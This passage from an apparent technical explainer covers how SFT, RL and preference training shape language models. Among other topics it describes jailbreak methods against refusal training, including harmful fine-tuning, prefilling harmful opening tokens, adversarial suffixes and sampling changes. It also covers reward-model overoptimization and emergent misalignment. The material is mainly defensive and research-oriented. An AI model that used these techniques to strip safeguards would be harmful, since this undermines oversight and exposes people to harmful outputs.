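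They also object to comparing SFT on ordinary demonstrations with RL that has access to a checker, since the checker supplies information that the demonstrations lack. A fairer comparison would train SFT on solutions the checker had accepted. But their framework contains no experiments, and they do not offer a single way to measure what is within the model's reach. The line between elicitation and creation still depends on how many attempts one allows the model.

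### Predicting what RL will achieve

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tries to predict the gain from RL by measuring how often the starting model already produces complete solutions and whether it can carry out each necessary step in isolation. The idea builds on work by Yuan and colleagues, who found that models trained on two separate functions could learn through RL to combine them.

Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 58213 gives 82135 and then 12135. Each test problem needed two to four operations, including both F and G. Qu taught three small models either F alone or both operations, and gave some versions 100 or 300 examples of combined operations. Qu then trained all of them with the same RL, rewarding only fully correct solutions. The table gives pass@64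 before and after RL, in per cent.

| Training before RL | Qwen3 1.7B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0 |
| F, then 300 combinations | 3 to 38 | 2 to 24 | 9 to 55 |
| F and G | 0 to 0 | 0 to 50 | 0 to 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 18 to 48 | 63 to 99 | 7 to 32 |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 89 to 100 | 99 to 100 | 53 to 97 |

Three models had learned both operations and performed each one almost perfectly, but two of them never learned to combine the operations through RL. With 100 examples of combinations, all three improved. RL therefore needed models that could already produce a complete solution at least occasionally, so that it had something to reinforce.

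Gemma looks like an exception because it went from 0 to 50% without any examples of combinations. But Qu checked its training problems and found that, before RL, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts. It had solved none of the test problems at that point, so a pass@k of zero on one set of problems was a poor guide to whether the model would find correct solutions to another set during RL.

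Measuring the steps separately was less useful. Models that learned only F and then saw 300 combinations still failed almost every test of G by itself, yet they used G correctly within some complete solutions and improved with RL. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that this measurement adds anything to the first. The experiments also involve only small models and an artificial task, and real mathematics problems rarely divide so neatly into steps.

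### What the examples and scores add

The results fit together better if we consider what information each kind of training adds. A pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit per response. It provides none if the model always passes or always fails, and about 0.29 bits if the model passes 5% of the time. The model generates the responses, so the score can only indicate which of the model's own attempts training should favour.

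Those bits can still add up over many responses. The RL stage of OLMo 2 32B used about 10 million, which could in principle provide up to 1.25 megabytes of information, twice the size of the program that took the pre-trained Olmo 3 7B to its best GSM8K score. Each update also changes the responses the model writes afterwards, so a solution that was very rare at first can become common enough for training to build on, as happened with Gemma.

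A written solution can contain far more information. If a model gives each token of a 1,000-token solution a probability of 0.6, the text carries about 740 bits. Many of those bits describe arbitrary choices of wording, and random characters would carry even more while teaching nothing useful. The number of bits matters less than whether the text contains steps that the model would rarely find by itself. R1's reasoning contained such steps for the smaller Qwen model, as did the examples of combined operations in Qu's experiment. LIMA used the same loss, but its examples mostly showed a model how to present what it already knew.

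A developer whose model solves a problem once in 50 attempts can rely on a checker and enough sampling to find correct solutions to train on. If the model never succeeds, the missing information has to come from another source, such as a teacher's solution, easier problems that lead up to the hard one, a tool, or more pre-training text on the subject.

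## How many steps are enough, and what goes wrong with too many?

A very short stage can change a model a great deal. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Meta had trained the model to refuse such requests. They used batches of 64 and a learning rate of 0.00002. The share of harmful test requests that the model answered rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. If they used AdamW, six updates could move each weight by at most about 0.00012, while the limit in the midtraining of OLMo 2 1B was about 0.9.

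### Why a few updates can be enough

A pre-training batch contains recipes, court rulings and code, and their gradients partly cancel. In a small dataset with a single style or purpose, the gradients mostly point in similar directions, both within a batch and from one step to the next. AdamW takes steps of similar size in both cases, so how far a weight moves depends on how consistent its direction is. Over 100 steps, a weight whose gradient always has the same sign moves about 100 times the learning rate, while one whose gradient has a random sign ends up only about 10 times the learning rate from where it started, because random steps add up as the square root of their number. Repeating the data over several epochs makes the direction more consistent.

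The model can also need only a small change. Raising the probability of a refusal from 10% to 90% takes a shift of 4.4 in the gap between two logits, and a response that begins as a refusal usually continues as one. Every prompt passes through the same weights, so the shift can carry over to requests unlike any in the examples.

### Steps, epochs and learning rate

A developer can get the same number of steps from one pass through a large dataset or several passes through a small one. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on mathematics, with equal computation. In most of the experiments, two epochs on half the examples gave better results than one epoch on all of them, so some repetition is useful.

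Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate reaches a given training loss in fewer steps, but it produces a different model. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models with about a billion weights each at a range of learning rates, then compared them at the same training loss. The models trained at higher rates did worse on six tests of general ability, and their hidden states had drifted further from those of the base model.

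Rofin and colleagues explain this by saying that drift grows in proportion to the size of a step, while the fall in loss levels off. Suppose a step of size $s$ lowers the loss by $s - s^2/2$. One step of size 1 lowers it by 0.5. Five steps of size 0.1, if each follows the same curve, lower it by 0.475 with half the drift. They recommend the smallest learning rate that still gives good results on the new task, which agrees with what Joshi and colleagues found about forgetting. But Rofin and colleagues measured only the training loss, so a developer can't determine that learning rate from their experiments.

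### When to stop

Developers usually save checkpoints during a run and keep the best one. They often judge checkpoints by the held-out loss, the loss on examples kept out of training. If it rises while the training loss keeps falling, the model is overfitting, meaning it is learning the particular examples instead of what they have in common. Developers also sample responses and grade them. In preference training and RL, they also track the KL divergence from the reference model, but that doesn't measure whether the model has improved.

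These signs can conflict. Suppose that early in SFT a model gives eight of ten held-out tokens a probability of 0.6 and the other two 0.3, and ranks a wrong token above each of those two. It ranks the correct token first eight times, and its average loss is 0.65. Later it gives nine of the tokens a probability of 0.95 and the last one 0.001. It now ranks the correct token first nine times, but its average loss has risen to 0.74 because its one confident mistake has a loss of 6.9.

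Kang and colleagues found that as they repeated the same SFT data for more epochs, accuracy in mathematics kept improving while the held-out loss rose and finally shot up. LIMA had also reported that held-out loss was a poor guide to the quality of its model's answers, and its checkpoint was picked by hand.

Choosing when to stop is harder with a mixture of datasets, because accuracy may peak at a different time on each one. In their paper on mSFT, Koh and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on ten datasets at once and tested it every quarter of an epoch. Accuracy on AQUA-RAT, a set of algebra problems, peaked after 1.25 epochs, while accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, peaked after 2.75. Most open models are trained on all their SFT data for the same number of epochs. One exception is Nvidia's Nemotron-4, which was trained for one epoch on code and then three on general data.

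Dropping each dataset at its own peak doesn't fully solve the problem, because removing one changes the gradients for the rest. When Koh and colleagues removed the first dataset to overfit, the best stopping points of the other nine moved by an average of 0.91 epochs across the models they tested. Their method therefore removes datasets one at a time. It trains on all of them for a while, finds the one that peaked first, returns to the checkpoint at that peak, drops that dataset and continues with the others.

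mSFT averaged 63.7% across six models and ten benchmarks, compared with 61.9% for ordinary SFT. A simpler version that finds all the peaks in one trial run scored 63.4%, so most of the gain comes from letting datasets stop at different times. The gain may be somewhat inflated, because Koh and colleagues used the same validation questions to choose checkpoints and to report scores, and mSFT involves more such choices.

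Their results also show that the best number of epochs varies widely between models. With the same data and ordinary SFT, the best checkpoint came after half an epoch for Qwen2.5 0.5B, two epochs for Qwen2.5 7B and 9.75 epochs for OLMo 2 1B.

### The best SFT model may be a poor start for RL

If RL comes next, a developer should care about the score after RL, which SFT scores predict only loosely. Kang and colleagues trained hundreds of models with SFT and then RL, using more than a million GPU-hours. In one set of runs with Llama 3 8B, accuracy after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in accuracy after RL. Mistral NeMo 12B kept improving for up to four epochs of SFT, but its post-RL results stopped improving after two. For Qwen3 4B, SFT raised the score well above the base model's, but more SFT made the post-RL result worse.

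They then looked for better predictors. The table shows how well each measure, taken after SFT, predicted the models' ranking by accuracy after RL. A value of 1 means the predicted ranking was perfect.

| Measure after SFT | Llama 3 8B | Mistral NeMo 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Pass@64 probably works well because it measures how often RL will have a correct attempt to reinforce. The rising held-out loss predicted worse results in RL, even though accuracy was improving at the time. Held-out loss is only useful for comparing runs on the same data, because different datasets have different held-out examples.

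In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (February 2026), Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that scores before RL can be misleading in the same way for the choice of loss. They trained models on logic puzzles with a range of SFT losses, followed by identical RL. One loss ignored tokens to which the model gave a low probability, as did the mask that Li, Qiu and colleagues had used successfully in mathematics. This loss gave Qwen3 1.7B the best score before RL and the worst after it. Pass@k with many attempts did not always rank these models correctly either, so it seems more reliable for choosing data or epochs than for choosing a loss.

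Zhang and colleagues blame the gap between the teacher's text and the student's own. SFT can teach a student to begin a solution the way its teacher does, although the student would rarely continue it that way. In RL the student then starts down paths it can't finish. Their remedy, PEAR, weights each token by how likely the student is to write the rest of the solution, relative to the teacher:

$$w_t = \gamma^{\,T-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}$$

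Here $T$ is the length of the solution and $\gamma$ is 0.999. To keep the product stable, PEAR limits each ratio, so one unlikely token lowers the weight of the tokens before it by at most 8%, and 50 unlikely tokens lower it by at most 98%. PEAR bases a token's weight on everything that follows it, whereas DFT and similar methods use only the token itself.

After RL, Qwen3 4B averaged 43% in mathematics when trained with PEAR, compared with 39% with ordinary SFT. Qwen3 8B averaged 41%, compared with 35%. The largest gain, from 14% to 39%, was on a model with 1.5 billion weights that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1. With ordinary SFT, that model scored half as much as a Qwen mathematics model of the same size, so PEAR may have helped mainly by not damaging it.

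### When the reward rises and quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far training can raise a reward model's score before the real quality of the responses falls. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then trained a language model to score well on the smaller ones. The score from the small models kept rising, while the score from the large one rose and then fell.

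For RL, the true score followed a simple curve. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. With $\alpha$ at 1 and $\beta$ at 0.5, the true score peaks at a KL divergence of 7.4, and by 55 the whole gain has disappeared. Larger reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, allowed more improvement before the decline. In this experiment a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping earlier.

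DPO training can go too far in the same way, even though it has no separate reward model. In a 2024 follow-up to Gao and colleagues' work, Rafailov and colleagues trained models of three sizes to write summaries, using DPO and two related losses. As the models moved away from the reference model, the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred rose and then fell, often before the end of the first epoch. The DPO loss can keep falling throughout, and the KL divergence alone doesn't show where the peak is. To find it, developers need to generate new responses and have them evaluated by a judge that wasn't used in training.

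### Safety training that covers only the first few words

A model can also score well when training has changed its behavior too little. When Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful requests, 96.1% of its responses began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then forced base models, which had no safety training, to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". This reduced harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% of requests for Llama 2 7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma 7B, because pre-training had already taught both models how a refusal continues.

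Safety training can succeed by changing only the opening of a response. The probability of a harmful response is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token, so bringing the first factor close to zero makes the whole response unlikely. Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their base versions on harmful answers and found that the KL divergence between the two models was concentrated in the first few tokens.

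Models get little training on how to stop once they have begun a harmful response. People don't write SFT examples that start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse halfway. In RL, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never samples a harmful opening. An attacker can exploit this gap by supplying the first words of the response.

To remedy this, Qi and colleagues put such text into the data. They wrote 256 examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time an example was drawn during training, the response began with up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer before the refusal. Only the refusal counted towards the loss, so the model learned to recover from a bad start without learning to produce one. They also mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other behaviour. The table shows the share of harmful requests for which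 each attack worked.

| Attack | Original model | With recovery examples |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Supplying 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adding an optimised string to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varying the sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. It remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples, however, and for this Qi and colleagues designed a different loss. It multiplies the usual weight of each response token by

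$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

Each token's weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was in the original aligned model. $\beta_t$ is 2 for the second to fifth tokens and 0.1 from the sixth onwards. A rise of 2 in a token's log-probability therefore reduces its weight to 0.04 among the early tokens, but only to 0.90 among the later ones. Fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples with this loss led to harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for ordinary SFT.

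The constrained loss also helped when the fine-tuning data was harmless. Ordinary SFT on summaries of conversations raised Llama's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the constrained loss, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the model learned the task almost as well. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models on its own servers could require this loss. It offers no protection once the weights are public, because anyone can then train with an ordinary loss.

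Later work suggests that models detect more than their output shows. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that open an assistant's turn into the middle of a response and reads the hidden state there. It reports that this made harmful and harmless responses easier to tell apart as the response went on. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still intervenes early in the response but replaces the stock refusal with a written assessment of the request and a decision. It describes current safety training as shallow based on Qi and colleagues' work, which tested models from 2023 and 2024, so it isn't separate evidence about the newest systems.

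### Do models drift back to their pre-training behaviour?

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose a more general reason why alignment is fragile. They treat a model as a compressor of all its training data and derive that adding a little new data worsens the fit to each older dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pre-training text is 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data worsens about 1,000 times as fast as the fit to the pre-training text. They call this property elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches more. The derivation assumes that the model fits all the data jointly, but real training goes through the data in order, and recent text can have a far larger effect than its size suggests.

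In their main experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 of the opposite kind. Models trained on more safe or positive examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The fall was steep at first and then levelled off. It was also steeper in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pre-training. The effect of earlier training on the speed of the fall is stronger evidence that something pulls a model towards its pre-training than the fall itself. The fall alone doesn't prove such a pull, because the second round of data directly taught the opposite behaviour.

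Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain the same pattern without a special role for pre-training. Training on new text pushes down whatever the model currently predicts most strongly, as with "blue" in the earlier example. Let $S$ be the probability of an aligned response, $q_i$ the next-token probabilities within aligned responses and $r_i$ those within misaligned ones. In the simplest case, the push on alignment is

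$$F = -S\sum_i q_i^2 + (1-S)\sum_i r_i^2$$

If $S$ is 0.95 and every aligned response opens with the same token, the first term is −0.95. With ten equally likely openings, the term is only −0.095. A model that always refuses in the same words is therefore easier to push off course, which suggests that varied training examples would help. The full equation multiplies this push by $S(1-S)$, which is small when $S$ is near 1, so the theory doesn't imply that the best-aligned model always falls fastest.

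The formula applies in both directions, so a strongly misaligned model should be just as easy to reverse. Huang and colleagues confirmed this in experiments. They also found that a model that had lost its alignment regained it faster than it had first acquired it, so some effect of the earlier training had remained.

Tice and colleagues looked for elasticity by fine-tuning their models further on harmless Python programming conversations, and did not find it. The rate of misaligned choices stayed about where post-training had left it, whatever the models had seen in pre-training. Reversal seems to depend on what the new examples contain. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends Ji and colleagues' idea to individual examples and attributes most of the reversion to those with large gradients. The 164 contrary examples in the dispatcher experiments probably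 had large gradients too.

### Longer pre-training can make fine-tuning harder

The number of pre-training steps matters too. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) gave the same instruction training to checkpoints from OLMo-1B's pre-training. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, however, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval and about 2% lower on science questions than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint, and was no better than the 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint.

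They found no such decline in 7B models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The decline in OLMo-1B appeared at about 2,500 tokens per weight, while a 7B model trained on 3 trillion tokens has had only about 430 and Olmo 3 32B about 170. Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, is much closer, at nearly 1,900. But nobody has shown that this ratio determines whether the decline occurs.

To find the cause, Springer and colleagues pre-trained small models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the finished weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models pre-trained on more tokens, and so did fine-tuning at the same learning rate. A lower rate could prevent the damage from fine-tuning, but sometimes the model then learned the new task less well.

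Rofin and colleagues suspect that the falling learning rate at the end of pre-training makes models forget more after fine-tuning. They measured how much random noise changes the predictions of SmolLM3 3B and Apertus 8B, two models whose developers held the rate constant for most of pre-training. This sensitivity stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then rose sharply. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues don't claim to have proved causation, and the falling rate can't be the only cause, since Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero in all their small models and still found an effect of pre-training length.

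Other pre-training settings also affect how well a model does after fine-tuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports an experiment in which nine versions of a 1B OLMo 2 model, pre-trained with different weight decays and learning rates, were each fine-tuned on six reasoning datasets. Stronger weight decay gave better fine-tuned models at every learning rate, and the version with the best pre-training results was not always the best after fine-tuning. Choosing a base model by its scores before fine-tuning can therefore mislead a developer, much as choosing an SFT checkpoint by its scores before RL can.

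### Narrow training with broad effects

A model may also learn more from a short stage than anyone intended. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o for one epoch on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. On a selected set of open questions about unrelated subjects, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

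In a control experiment, the broad misalignment did not appear when the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. The assistant's responses were the same and only the prompts differed, so what the model learned depended on what the code implied about the assistant in that context. With the number of steps held constant, training on many different examples produced more misalignment than repeating a small set.

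A later explanation is consistent with how little short training runs change the weights. Soligo, Turner and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice and found that the misalignment stayed within medicine only if they added a KL penalty on other subjects. Without the penalty, the models became generally misaligned, because this lowered the loss more for a given change in the weights than becoming harmful only in medicine.

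OpenAI researchers traced the effect in their own models partly to an internal feature that was active on text about morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature made a model more misaligned, and suppressing it reduced the misalignment. The model had already learned about such characters in pre-training, and fine-tuning made it more likely to act like one. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored the model's alignment.
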